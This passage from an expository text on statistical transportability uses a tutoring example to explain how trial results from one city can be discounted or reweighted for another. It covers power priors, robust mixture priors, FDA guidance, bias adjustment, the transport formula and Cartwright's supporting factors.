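### Congruence as a correlation

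Now suppose the official doubts that tutoring programmes achieve much on average. A sceptical prior expresses this doubt as a distribution for μ, centred on zero with a standard deviation, ω, of 0.20. Before the trial, the effect in each city has a variance of ω² + τ² = 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. The two effects have only μ in common, so their covariance is ω² = 0.04. The correlation between them is

ρ = ω² / (ω² + τ²) = 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.8

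The trial's result varies for one more reason, sampling error, so its variance is 0.05 + 0.0025 = 0.0525. With bell-shaped distributions centred on zero, the best guess at an effect is the result multiplied by the covariance between the two and divided by the variance of the result:

first city: 0.30 × 0.05 / 0.0525 = 0.286

second city: 0.30 × 0.04 / 0.0525 = 0.229

The second estimate is 0.8 times the first because the correlation, ρ, is 0.8. The trial provides information about the second city only through the first, and someone who knew θ₁ exactly would expect θ₂ to be ρθ₁. The ratio would therefore be 0.8 for a trial of any size. Sampling error shrinks both estimates, and the mismatch between cities shrinks the second one further.

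This defines congruence precisely as the correlation between the true effects in two settings. In the next table, ω stays at 0.20 and τ varies.

| τ | Multiplier (ρ) | Expected effect, first city | Expected effect, second city | Standard deviation, second city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
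| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.44 |

The multiplier falls towards zero as τ grows but never becomes negative, so it needs no floor, unlike a subtractive penalty. It also shrinks gains and losses by the same proportion. If the trial had found a loss of 0.30, the official would expect a loss of 0.229 in the second city. Because the uncertainty grows as the estimate shrinks, the model also allows for the possibility of harm. With τ at 0.10, the chance that tutoring lowers scores in the second city is about 5 percent.

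The multiplier depends on the official's prior beliefs about average effects as well as on the two cities. With the same τ of 0.10, it would be 0.94 if ω were 0.40 and 0.50 if ω were 0.10, because an official who already expects average effects to be tiny will attribute more of a striking result to local circumstances. It also pulls estimates towards the prior mean, which need not be zero. If similar programmes raised scores by 0.20 on average and the trial found only 0.10, the official should expect about 0.12 in the second city.

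### Power priors

A power prior weakens outside data without modelling the settings they came from. Ibrahim and Chen (2000), in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*, define it by raising the likelihood of the outside data to a power *a* between 0 and 1:

prior for the new study ∝ (likelihood of the outside data)^*a* × initial prior

The likelihood measures how well each possible effect explains the data. A power of 1 counts the outside data in full, and a power of 0 ignores them. For a bell-shaped likelihood, the power leaves the peak where it was and divides the variance by *a*. The tutoring estimate stays at 0.30, and its variance becomes 0.05²/*a*. Setting this equal to the variance from the hierarchical model gives

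*a* = 0.05² / (0.05² + 2τ²) = 0.0025 / 0.0225 = 0.11

A trial needs about 1,600 pupils to reach a standard error of 0.05 if half of them receive tutoring and the researchers don't adjust for earlier scores. At a power of 0.11, those pupils carry as much weight as about 180 pupils from the second city.

Chen and Ibrahim (2006), in *The relationship between the power prior and hierarchical models*, derive such links for a much wider class of models, treating the hierarchical model as the "gold standard". The right power falls as the outside study grows, so "foreign trials count for 11 percent" cannot be a general rule. When τ is 0.10, a trial in the first city can count for at most about 200 local pupils, however many it enrols, but a fixed power of 0.11 would count a trial of 160,000 pupils as nearly 18,000. The equivalence also holds only if the official has no prior view of μ. With the sceptical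 prior, no single power reproduces both the estimate and its uncertainty.

Ibrahim and Chen show how much a result can depend on the weight given to outside data. They reanalysed an American trial of the AIDS drug AZT in 183 patients with inherited clotting disorders, using an earlier trial of 823 other patients as outside data. Instead of fixing the power, they gave it a prior distribution and updated it with the data. When the power averaged 0.02 after updating, the coefficient for treatment was −0.12 (negative values favour the drug), with a 95 percent interval from −0.82 to 0.57. When it averaged 0.53, the coefficient was −0.36 and the interval, −0.72 to −0.01, just excluded zero. They describe the intervals as not too sensitive to moderate changes in the prior for the power, but only the heaviest of their five weightings gave clear evidence that AZT worked. They advise reporting several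 weightings and never relying on one.

The drop from a prior centred on 0.50 to an average of 0.02 is partly an artefact, so it is weaker evidence that the trials disagreed than it appears. The likelihood of 823 yes-or-no outcomes is tiny, and raising it to a higher power makes it smaller still, so the formula is biased towards low powers even when two trials agree. *Normalised* power priors correct for this. Software now offers both versions, as the manual *Bayesian Analysis of Generalized Linear Models with Historical Data* (2026) shows.

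### Borrowing less when local data disagree

Suppose the second city runs a pilot with 400 pupils, which gives an estimate with a standard error of 0.10. The city can then check the outside trial against its own result. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) distinguishes static from dynamic discounting. Static discounting borrows the same amount from the outside data whatever the local results are, while dynamic discounting borrows less when the two sources conflict. A power prior with a fixed power is static.

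*Commensurate priors*, which Hobbs and colleagues proposed in 2011, are dynamic because they treat the likely size of the gap between the two settings as unknown and estimate it from both sets of data. In a simplified version, suppose an official gives equal odds to a gap with a standard deviation of 0.05 and one with a standard deviation of 0.50. If the pilot finds a gain of 0.25, close to the trial's 0.30, the chance that the cities are closely matched rises from 50 to 79 percent. If the pilot finds a loss of 0.20, that chance falls below 1 percent, and the trial loses nearly all its influence.

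To build a *robust meta-analytic-predictive prior*, statisticians fit a hierarchical model to several outside trials and use it to predict the effect in a new setting. Schmidli, Gsteiger and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors in Clinical Trials with Historical Control Information*, mix this prediction with a vague distribution that allows for almost any effect. The local data then shift weight towards whichever of the two predicted them better.

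For tutoring, the informative part could be the earlier prediction of 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.15, given a weight of 0.80. The vague part could be centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the estimate for the second city after four possible pilot results.

| Pilot result | Trial counted in full | Fixed discount (*a* = 0.11) | Robust mixture | Final weight on informative part |
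|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.96 |
| 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.92 |
| −0.20 | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.15 | 0.33 |
| −0.30 | 0.18 | −0.12 | −0.28 | 0.08 |

When the pilot and trial results are roughly similar, the mixture behaves like the fixed discount. When the pilot shows a loss of 0.30, the mixture gives the trial almost no weight, while the fixed discount still pulls the estimate upwards.

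Making the vague part of the mixture vaguer makes the analysis less cautious, although it looks like a cautious choice. With a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1, the vague part spreads its probability so thinly that it gives every realistic result a very low probability. After a pilot loss of 0.20, the informative part would then keep a weight of 0.83 instead of 0.33, and the city would borrow far more from a trial that its own data contradict.

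*Elastic priors* are the method most similar to congruence levels. An analyst calculates what FDA calls a "congruence measure" from the outside and local data, then uses a function to convert it into a degree of borrowing between 0 and 1. The degree of borrowing therefore depends on the data rather than on a rater's impression of the two settings. But someone still has to choose the function, and FDA notes that any choice can be hard to justify because so many are possible.

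None of these methods can detect a conflict without local results. In the original tutoring problem, the second city has no trial, so a mixture weight of 0.80 stays at 0.80.

### Why one outside study cannot supply τ

The size of every discount so far depends on τ, and the first city's trial contains no information about τ. Its result of 0.30 could come from a common mean of 0.30 with no spread between cities, or from a common mean of 0.10 with this city lying 0.20 above that mean.

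A local pilot helps only slightly, because it adds just one comparison. Suppose it finds a gain of 0.10. The squared difference from the trial is 0.04, of which sampling error should account for 0.0125 on average. Halving the remainder gives an estimate for τ² of 0.014, or a τ of about 0.12. But the 95 percent interval for τ runs from zero, which would mean the cities are identical, to about 4.5, which would mean they are implausibly different. Even dynamic methods therefore rely heavily on the analyst's prior assumptions about the gap. Neuenschwander, Capkun-Niggli and colleagues (2010), in *Summarizing historical information on controls in clinical trials*, call between-trial variation the key quantity when borrowing from past control groups. With few trials, most of the information about this variation has to come from elsewhere, such as other treatments that researchers have tested in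 many places.

### What happens to error rates

Statisticians test these methods by simulating thousands of studies with a known true effect and counting the wrong conclusions. Suppose the second city will adopt tutoring if the calculated probability of a benefit exceeds 97.5 percent. Its pilot is simple enough that we can calculate the results of such simulations directly.

| Method | Adopts when the true effect is zero | Adopts when the true effect is 0.20 |
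|---|---|---|
| Pilot alone | 2.5 percent | 52 percent |
| Robust mixture | 12 percent | 79 percent |
| Fixed discount (*a* = 0.11) | 15 percent | 84 percent |
| Trial counted in full | Almost 100 percent | Almost 100 percent |

Borrowing finds real benefits more often but also produces more false alarms. This trade-off is unavoidable here because every method in the table amounts to setting a minimum gain that the pilot must show. That minimum is 0.196 when the pilot is used alone and 0.102 under the fixed discount. If the city insisted on a false-alarm rate of 2.5 percent, it would have to raise the minimum back to 0.196, and the advantage of borrowing would disappear.

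FDA expects borrowing to raise this error rate, and recommends against using the increase to measure how much an analysis borrows. It argues that anyone who borrows has assumed the outside data are relevant, so it is inconsistent to judge the analysis by what happens when there is no effect. This argument is fair if the prior is right. With a τ of 0.10 and no sceptical prior, the chance that tutoring has no benefit in the second city is only about 2 percent before the pilot begins. But an official who distrusts the value of τ has good reason to ask what happens if the effect there is zero.

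FDA also argues that dynamic methods limit the damage because they borrow little when local results are close to zero, but this depends on the size of the local study. If the tutoring pilot found an effect of exactly zero, the weight on the informative part of the mixture would *rise* from 0.80 to 0.85. A pilot of 400 pupils is too small for a result of zero to conflict seriously with a prediction of 0.30 give or take 0.15, and the vague part predicted zero less well than the informative part did. FDA asks companies to simulate a wide range of true effects, including no effect in the target population, which would reveal the problem.

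### Asking experts about each bias

When the data cannot supply a discount, Turner and colleagues ask people who know the subject. Their method, bias-adjusted meta-analysis, gives each internal and external bias its own distribution. For biases that add to or subtract from an effect, the arithmetic is

adjusted estimate = study estimate − average internal bias − average external bias

adjusted variance = sampling variance + internal variance + external variance + τ²

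Here τ² covers only the variation that the stated biases leave unexplained.

For each bias, assessors mark a range that they think is twice as likely to contain the true value as not. Turner and colleagues prefer this 67 percent range because people judge moderate probabilities better than extreme ones. They treat its midpoint as the mean bias and half its width as the standard deviation. If a panel thought differences between the cities made the tutoring result too high by 0 to 0.20, the external bias would have a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.10. With no internal bias and no leftover variation, the estimate would fall to 0.20 and its standard error would rise to 0.11.

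Assessors first rate a bias as none, low, medium or high, and each rating corresponds to a band of relative risks. The ratings resemble congruence levels, but they lead to a range instead of a deduction. If a bias could plausibly change the relative risk by a factor of 0.7 in either direction, which is the boundary between medium and high, the standard error of a trial with ten events in each group rises by 28 percent, as if the trial had only about six events in each group.

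Some biases grow with the size of the effect. A study that uses a larger dose than the target programme will exaggerate a strong effect more than a weak one, and can't create an effect where there is none. For these biases, assessors state a multiplier and a range for it.

Their reanalysis of studies of Rhesus-negative women looked at anti-D immunoglobulin, which stops a pregnant woman from forming antibodies that could harm her next baby. A Swedish study in the 1970s compared treated women with women from an earlier, overlapping period. It gave one large dose, while the British programme would give two smaller ones. Two of 529 treated women formed antibodies, compared with 10 of 645 others, an odds ratio of 0.24 (95 percent interval 0.05 to 1.10). Adjusting for all biases raised the ratio to 0.37 and widened the interval to 0.03 to 4.68. This reduced the study's information from the equivalent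 of nearly eleven cases in total to about three.

Three years later, *Routine Antenatal Anti-D Prophylaxis in Women Who Are Rh(D) Negative* (Turner, Lloyd-Jones and colleagues, 2012) repeated the exercise with ten studies. This time, specialists in the treatment judged the external biases, and a separate panel, mostly statisticians, judged the internal ones.

| Analysis | Odds ratio | 95 percent interval |
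|---|---|---|
| Two most relevant studies only (official British appraisal) | 0.37 | 0.21–0.65 |
| Eight studies, unadjusted (2009) | 0.28 | 0.17–0.46 |
| Eight studies, adjusted for additive biases | 0.29 | 0.14–0.57 |
| Eight studies, adjusted for all biases | 0.25 | 0.11–0.56 |
| Ten studies, unadjusted (2012) | 0.25 | 0.18–0.36 |
| Ten studies, adjusted for all biases | 0.31 | 0.17–0.56 |

The treatment clearly works in every analysis. The adjustment widened the interval both times, but it moved the estimate away from "no effect" in 2009 and towards it in 2012, so the widening looks more dependable than the shift. Different assessors and two extra studies were enough to reverse the shift, even though the four assessors in 2009, who were the paper's own authors, had agreed fairly well, with separate results of 0.25, 0.26, 0.26 and 0.31.

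Turner and colleagues treat the variation that remains between studies after adjustment as a check on their method, since perfect adjustment would leave none. In their 2009 paper, adjustment reduced the estimated variance between studies from 0.05 to zero. This supports the method less than it seems to, because the uncertainty attached to each study also almost tripled. The adjusted results agreed more closely, but wide enough uncertainty ranges would make any set of studies look consistent.

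The adjusted intervals may also still be too narrow, because the method assumes that biases are independent from study to study. An expert who misjudges the effect of a larger dose will misjudge it in every study that used one. The method is also slow. One person needed at least three hours to describe each study, and every assessor needed about two more to read and judge it. That much time is reasonable for a national health policy or a city's tutoring budget, but not for a software team with dozens of small decisions to record.

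### How drug regulators borrow evidence

When a company has tested a drug in adults and wants approval for children, regulators must decide how far the adult evidence applies. ICH's *Pediatric Extrapolation* (2024), known as E11A, is a guideline for this case from the council that sets common standards for drug regulators. It took effect in the European Union in January 2025, according to EMA's *ICH E11A Guideline on pediatric extrapolation* (2024), and the American version is FDA's *E11A Pediatric Extrapolation* (2024). The more similar adults and children are in disease course, drug action and response to treatment, the more the adult evidence can support. RAPS (2024), a society for regulatory professionals, reported that the final version presents extrapolation as a continuum and adds Bayesian methods to the possible approaches.

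Under FDA's draft guidance on Bayesian methods, announced on 12 January 2026, companies justify their own discount for outside data because the guidance has no table of penalties. Its recommendations are non-binding and marked "not for implementation". FDA recommends that a company base the discount on a comparison of the populations, treatments, outcomes and measurements, the age of the data and any changes in standard care. The company should also express the borrowed evidence as an equivalent number of patients in the target population, show how the conclusion changes with more or less borrowing, and account for any evidence it left out. RAPS reported that the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, worried that companies could find parts of this too burdensome.

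FDA says some discount is usually necessary because the adult results would otherwise often be enough to declare success before any child had taken the drug, and could overwhelm the results of the children's trial. It suggests keeping the expected benefit close to the adult figure and widening the uncertainty around it. The hierarchical model does the same when the analyst has no prior view of the mean.

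FDA's *LEADER 3D*, a case study, describes the earlier approval of belimumab for children with lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the body. The company recruited only 93 of the 100 children it had planned for. After a year, 52.8 percent of those on belimumab had responded, compared with 43.6 percent of those on placebo. The odds ratio was 1.5, with an interval from 0.6 to 3.5. On their own, these figures imply only about an 80 percent chance that the drug works in children. Two adult trials had found odds ratios of 1.5 and 1.8 in more than 1,100 patients taking the same dose or a placebo.

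At FDA's request, the company combined the trials using a robust mixture prior. One part contained the adult results, and the other was equivalent to a handful of patients with no overall benefit. The analysts tried every weight from 0 to 1 for the adult part. The probability that belimumab works in children reached 97.5 percent once that weight was at least 0.55. FDA's reviewers judged such a weight reasonable because the disease, the blood levels of the drug and the measured outcome were all similar in adults and children, and the agency approved the drug.

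The 0.55 is the weight at which the conclusion changes, not an estimate of how relevant the adult trials were. The reviewers had only to decide whether the true relevance was above it. It is the weight before the analysis takes account of the children's results, so it does not mean that adults supplied 55 percent of the evidence. The final weight was higher because the children's results resembled the adults'. The main weakness is that the analysis came after the children's results were known, so the reviewers could see which weight they needed. FDA now advises companies to plan such analyses in advance.

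Reporting the tipping point is still more informative than applying a fixed penalty, because a reader who would give the adult trials a weight of only 0.4 can see that the conclusion no longer follows. The second city could likewise report a tipping point for τ. Suppose it will adopt tutoring if there is at least an 80 percent chance of a gain of 0.10 or more. The trial meets that standard if τ is below about 0.16 with no prior view of the common mean, or below about 0.11 with the sceptical prior. The official needs good reason to believe that τ is below the limit, but doesn't need its exact value.

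## Replacing a penalty with a causal account of the differences

A hierarchical model treats differences between cities as random variation, but some of those differences may have a known cause. An official who knows the cause can adjust for it directly, as a clinic could adjust for its patients' ages when predicting the effect of the blood-pressure drug.

Suppose tutoring in the first city raised scores by 0.50 standard deviations among pupils who were behind at the start and by 0.10 among the rest. Half the pupils were behind, so the average was 0.30. For any other city where tutoring does the same for each group,

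predicted effect = share behind × 0.50 + share not behind × 0.10

| Share of pupils behind | Predicted effect | Implied multiplier | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 0.18 | 0.6 | 0.07–0.29 |
| 50 percent (first city) | 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.20–0.40 |
| 80 percent | 0.42 | 1.4 | 0.31–0.53 |

The intervals account only for sampling error. Both groups of pupils supplied plenty of data, so the intervals are not much wider than the trial's own.

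The cities in the top and bottom rows both differ from the first city by 30 percentage points, so someone grading similarity would probably give them the same congruence level. But tutoring should work better in the city where 80 percent of pupils are behind, and less well in the other. Any multiplier below 1 would move the estimate for the 80 percent city in the wrong direction, as it would have for GiveWell's iron-fortified flour.

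### The transport formula

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, work out when such calculations are valid. They complain that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". They say earlier writers listed threats to external validity but seldom stated the assumptions that would permit a transfer, because stating an assumption invites criticism.

In their main example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to predict the effect in New York, where people are older on average. The transport formula is

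P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z)

Here z is age, y is the outcome, and do(x) means giving everyone treatment x. The asterisk marks New York, and Σ sums over all ages. Researchers take the results for each age group in Los Angeles and weight them by the share of New Yorkers in that group. They need New York's age distribution and a Los Angeles trial that reports results by age, but nobody in New York has to receive the treatment. The tutoring calculation uses the same formula, with the pupils' starting level as z.

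The formula assumes that people of the same age respond alike in both cities. To make such assumptions explicit, Pearl and Bareinboim draw a *selection diagram*. Arrows connect each variable to the variables it may affect, and a square points to any variable whose causes may work differently in the two places. An analyst who leaves out a square assumes that this part of the process is the same in both. The transport formula is valid if the measured features block every route from the squares to the outcome. In the example, this means that researchers who know someone's age can't predict that person's response any better by also knowing that the person lives in New York.

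The right calculation depends on where the squares are.

| What may differ between the places | What to do with the trial's results |
|---|---|
| Who chooses to take the treatment | Use them unchanged, because randomisation removes this difference |
| How common a feature such as age is | Weight them by the target's mix of ages |
| How well a stand-in reflects that feature | Use them unchanged |
| How the treatment affects an intermediate step, such as cholesterol | Weight them by cholesterol levels among treated and untreated people in the target |
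| How the outcome responds to the treatment | Usually nothing, without new data from the target |

The stand-in is the easiest case to get wrong. Suppose the second city classes 80 percent of its pupils as behind only because its test is harder, and its pupils know as much as those in the first city. Reweighting would predict a gain of 0.42, but the correct prediction is still 0.30. The 80 percent figure looks the same whether the pupils or the tests differ, so the official has to find out how the city produced it. Pearl and Bareinboim make the same point with language skills that stand in for age, and conclude that whether a result transfers is a causal question that statistics alone can't settle.

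The cholesterol calculation also requires that people in the target who take the drug do not have different cholesterol levels for some other reason, such as a better diet.

Sometimes no calculation can transfer the result. Suppose the second city's tutors may use a different teaching method, so the official draws a square pointing directly at test scores. The new method could work as well as the old one in one model and do nothing in another. Both models fit the first city's trial and every record from the second city, because nobody there has received tutoring. More data of the same kinds would not show which model is right, so the official would need a pilot or a further assumption about how the methods compare. Pearl and Bareinboim prove that a transfer is impossible in the same way, by finding two models that fit all the available data but give different answers.

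Their follow-up, *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013), gives a procedure that finds a correct formula whenever one exists. The procedure depends on an accurate diagram, and Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that analysts must already know, at least roughly, where the two populations differ. If an analyst leaves out a square that belongs in the diagram, the procedure will approve a transfer it should have rejected.

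### Weighting a trial to match the target

Dividing pupils into groups stops working when many features matter. Ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 groups, so a trial of 1,600 pupils would average fewer than two per group. Statisticians therefore weight individuals instead. They pool the trial's participants with a sample from the target population and fit a model to estimate the odds that someone with given features belongs to the target sample. They then weight each participant by those odds, so people who are rare in the trial but common in the target count for more. Stephen Cole and Elizabeth Stuart published an early application in 2010, using the HIV trial ACTG 320.

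With a single feature, the weight for each group of pupils is its share in the city divided by its share in the trial. For a city where 20 percent of pupils are behind, each trial pupil who is behind gets a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and every other pupil gets 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. The weighted trial gives an effect of 0.18, as before.

Dahabreh and colleagues compare weighting with other estimators in *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (2018). One alternative uses the trial to model outcomes under each treatment, then predicts both outcomes for everyone in the target sample. *Doubly robust* estimators combine the two approaches and give the right answer in large samples if either the weighting model or the outcome model is correct. In an example comparing surgery with medical treatment, the difference in outcomes was 3.0 percentage points in the trial, 1.9 after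 weighting and 1.3 with the outcome model. But each interval was more than 11 points wide and included zero, so the surgery data can't show whether the populations differ.

*Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* (2025), a review, describes a similar analysis of ACTG 175, another HIV trial. Adding didanosine to zidovudine raised two-year event-free survival by 13 percentage points in the trial and by an estimated 10 points in the American target population. The implied multiplier of about 0.77 comes from patients' characteristics instead of a table of penalties. The review classes the result as exploratory because the researchers chose their methods after the trial, and it recommends choosing the features, the model and a benchmark in advance.

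Such analyses need a sample that represents the target well. *Bayesian Propensity Score Predictive Inference for Extending Trial Findings to Target Populations* (2026) extends the CODIACS Vanguard trial to All of Us, an American research cohort, and distinguishes the people with available health records from the wider population they are supposed to represent. If the records leave out people who rarely see a doctor, the weights will match the trial to the wrong population.

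Analysts also have to choose an effect measure that transfers. *Transporting summary measures of relative effects from randomised trials* (2026) examines hormone treatment for breast cancer. In its simulations, risk ratios transferred correctly if analysts allowed for different effects in different kinds of patients. Hazard ratios, which compare how quickly events occur in two groups, could fail to transfer simply because one population contained more patients with a poor outlook. This happens because an overall hazard ratio isn't an average of the subgroup ratios. Many trials report only a hazard ratio, which complicates medicine's default of carrying relative effects over unchanged.

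#### Overlap and unmeasured modifiers

Weighting works only if every kind of person in the target had some chance of joining the trial, a condition statisticians call *overlap* or *positivity*. Suppose only 5 percent of the 1,600 pupils in the first city's trial, or 80 pupils, had been behind. To represent a city where 80 percent are behind, each of those 80 pupils would need a weight of 16. The standard error would rise from 0.05 to about 0.18, as if the trial had only about 125 pupils. If no pupil in the trial had been behind, weighting could not make up for their absence. The official could then restrict the prediction to pupils who are not behind, or extrapolate, which relies on the model being right.

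The participants must also resemble the target population in every feature that changes the effect, once the analyst has adjusted for the measured ones. Nobody can test this with the trial and target samples alone, but an analyst can calculate how badly the assumption would have to fail to change a decision:

error in the prediction = change in effect due to the unmeasured feature × difference in how common it is

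Suppose 20 percent of pupils in the second city are behind and its officials want a gain of at least 0.10. The predicted gain is 0.18, so the case for tutoring fails if the prediction is more than 0.08 too high. If help from parents adds 0.20 to the effect, an error that large would require such help to be more than 40 percentage points less common in the second city among pupils with the same starting level. An official who knows the city's families can judge whether that is plausible more easily than whether the two cities are "similar".

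### Cartwright on supporting factors

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright thinks most of this work remains to be done after a trial. In *Will This Policy Work for You?* (2012), she distinguishes the claim "it works somewhere", which a good trial can establish, from "it will work for us", which a policymaker needs to know. A policy usually needs supporting factors to produce its result, and a trial's average effect depends on which combinations of these factors its participants had. Mexico's Progresa programme, for example, paid mothers on condition that they used health services and sent their children to school. Its founder, Santiago Levy, said that some countries wanting to copy it lacked the clinics parents would need to visit.

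Cartwright's main example is a nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, which combined extra food, health measures and lessons for mothers. Malnutrition fell, and World Bank evaluators credited between half and three-quarters of the decline to this and other nutrition programmes in the area. Bangladesh copied the programme, but after six years malnutrition was as common in areas with the programme as in areas without it, according to Save the Children UK. Caregivers in the programme areas did know more about nutrition.

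The programme supplied food as well as lessons, so the obvious supporting factor was present. Cartwright traces the failure to how planners described what had worked. In Tamil Nadu, children who were given food ate more, but in Bangladesh families often gave the child the programme's food and passed the child's usual share to someone else. Mothers in Bangladesh also had less control over meals, because men did the shopping in rural areas and mothers-in-law, where present, were in charge of the domestic work. Rol and Cartwright (2012), in *Warranting the use of causal claims*, suggest that the principle the two places shared was to teach whoever distributes the food, which they say would probably be the nanny in Mayfair, a wealthy district of London.

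This explanation is plausible, but evaluators assembled it after the programme had failed. Only a sizeable minority of women lived with their mothers-in-law, so that factor can't account for the whole failure. But the economist Howard White identified it by reading anthropological research, which suggests that planners with better local knowledge could have found it too. A congruence level might have made them less confident without showing them that they should invite the mothers-in-law.

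Cartwright also criticises the US Department of Education's advice that schools look for successful trials in "school settings similar to yours". Cartwright finds this vague, because it doesn't specify which similarities matter, and wasteful, because a policymaker should want the best mix of supporting factors instead of the same mix as the trial. In a city with 20 percent of pupils behind, tutoring everyone would produce an average gain of 0.18. Tutoring only those who are behind would give them 0.50 each, or 0.10 averaged over all pupils. This option, which provides more than half the total benefit with a fifth of the places, couldn't be found by discounting the trial's average.

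### The extrapolator's circle

The reweighted predictions assume that tutoring helps pupils who are behind as much in the second city as in the first. Khosrowi (2019, *Extrapolation of causal effects*) points out that two populations can differ in how common a feature is, in how strongly it changes the effect, and in whether the treatment works through the same steps at all. Reweighting corrects only for the first of these. Khosrowi gives the example of extra teaching that helps pupils in one place but harms them in another, where classmates look down on anyone who needs it. If tutoring lowered scores by 0.05 among pupils who are behind, the average effect in a city where 80 percent are behind would be −0.02 instead of the predicted 0.42.

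To check, the official could tutor some struggling pupils in the second city and compare them with others. But that would measure the local effect directly, making the first city's trial unnecessary. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the *extrapolator's circle* in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*. Justifying the transfer may require knowing enough about the target to do without the source study.

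Steel's answer is *comparative process tracing*, in which researchers learn how a cause works in the source and then compare the target with it only at the stages where the two are most likely to differ. A late stage that every route to the outcome passes through is especially useful, because any earlier difference that matters should show up there. His main case is aflatoxin, a mould poison that causes liver cancer in some animals but affects species very differently. People exposed to it had high rates of liver cancer, but many also had hepatitis B, another major cause. Without first measuring the poison's effect on people, researchers could learn whether it was likely to cause cancer in them by comparing how rats and people process it.

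Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, reviews the book favourably and sets out Steel's conditions. The process in rats must not contain parts that push in opposite directions, and at least some people must have an intact version of it. If both conditions hold, aflatoxin promotes cancer in people too. This gives the effect's direction but not its size, so the second city couldn't use a similar argument about tutoring to judge whether to expect at least 0.10. Russo also objects that randomised trials usually don't show how a treatment works, which leaves Steel's method with little to compare. In *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing* (2022), a paper he first presented in 2008, Francesco Guala calls the method the best analysis of extrapolation so far, but suggests that some extrapolations may succeed without it.

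Khosrowi's criticism is more damaging for policy. In the aflatoxin case, people had already eaten the poison and developed cancer, and researchers wanted to know whether the poison had caused the cancer. A city considering a new tutoring programme has no tutored pupils yet, so it can't observe the late stages of the process. Khosrowi argues that the statistical records economists prefer won't show whether the process would be the same there, and that economists may need qualitative evidence such as interviews.

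The circle is a serious problem for anyone who wants proof that a result will transfer, but it matters less for a forecast. The second city can count its struggling pupils without tutoring anyone, and could revise its best guess from 0.30 to 0.18 or 0.42 on that count alone. Interviews with teachers might then reveal whether pupils would be ashamed to attend. Neither check confirms the figure of 0.50, but both are much cheaper than a trial.

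### Four questions before transferring a programme

*The Generalizability Puzzle* (Bates and Glennerster, 2017), published in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, turns similar ideas into a procedure for governments. The article comes from J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes. The table applies the procedure to a programme in rural India that ran regular vaccination camps and gave parents lentils for each visit. In villages with the programme, 39 percent of children completed their vaccinations, compared with 6 percent in villages without it.

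| Question | Answer for vaccination rewards |
|---|---|
| Why should the programme work? | Parents accept vaccines but put off later visits, and a small reward brings them back |
| Do local conditions fit? | Clinics open reliably, and most children get a first vaccine but many miss later ones |
| How strong is the evidence for the general behaviour? | Trials in several countries find that small costs deter people from preventive care |
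| Can local organisations deliver it? | Depends on the place: electronic payments may suit Karachi, and food may suit Sierra Leone |

Only one rigorous trial had tested vaccination rewards. Bates and Glennerster argue that the evidence is stronger than a single trial would provide, because many other trials support the claim about small costs. They also argue that a government does not always need to run its own trial first.

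In 2013 Rwanda's government asked about a Kenyan programme that taught teenagers that older men were more likely to have HIV. In the Kenyan trial, pregnancies with older men fell by more than 60 percent among girls given this information. A two-week survey in Rwanda found that most girls already knew older men were riskier. It also found that 42 percent of students thought more than a fifth of men in their twenties had HIV, when the true figure was under 2 percent. Accurate information could therefore have made unprotected sex seem safer, and J-PAL advised against the programme. The advice was sensible, but Rwanda did not run the programme, so nobody knows whether it would have failed.

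Chicago provides a better test, and it is close to the tutoring example. Researchers there designed a two-on-one tutoring programme for high-school boys who had fallen years behind. They drew on studies of intensive tutoring in Texas and on trials in Kenya and India, where children caught up quickly when teaching matched their level. The places had little in common, but in all of them teachers had reason to keep to a curriculum that many pupils could no longer follow. A randomised trial in Chicago then found large improvements in mathematics. However, this is one success, chosen by people who favour the method, and the prediction was only that tutoring would help, not by how much. A fair assessment would also need to include cases where the same reasoning led to a programme that failed.

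The procedure answers much of Cartwright's criticism, since its second question is a search for missing supporting factors. They still disagree about the third question. Bates and Glennerster expect basic patterns of behaviour to hold widely even when particular programmes don't, but Cartwright suspects that many such patterns depend on local arrangements. *External Validity and Policy Adaptation* (Williams 2018) shows that the problem also arises in medicine, where policymakers in Zimbabwe made a serious mistake by relying on foreign evidence about the HIV drug efavirenz without also using local information.

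### Predicting only the direction

A city may be able to predict that tutoring will help but not by how much. The political scientists Naoki Egami and Erin Hartman developed a test for this kind of prediction in 2023. They build on the four-part division used by Shadish and colleagues, which separates populations, treatments, outcomes and contexts. Predicting the size of an effect requires strong assumptions about each of these that matters, but predicting only its direction requires weaker ones.

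The test uses deliberate variation, such as trials of the same programme in several cities. Its main assumption is that the effect in the target lies somewhere between the smallest and largest effects in the places studied. Under this assumption, if tutoring helps in all of those places, it must also help in the target.

Suppose tutoring trials in four cities give one-sided p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.02 and 0.30. Each p-value is the probability of a result at least as favourable as the one observed if tutoring had no benefit. The test multiplies the smallest p-value by 4, the next by 3, the next by 2 and the largest by 1.

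| Claim | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|
| Tutoring helps in at least one city | 0.004 |
| At least two | 0.012 |
| At least three | 0.04 |
| All four | 0.30 |

At the usual threshold of 0.05, there is good evidence that tutoring helps in at least three cities, but not that it helps in all four. A fifth city could still resemble the doubtful one. The test also can't help an official who has only one trial, or whose city is more extreme than any studied.

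### When a cruder discount is what remains

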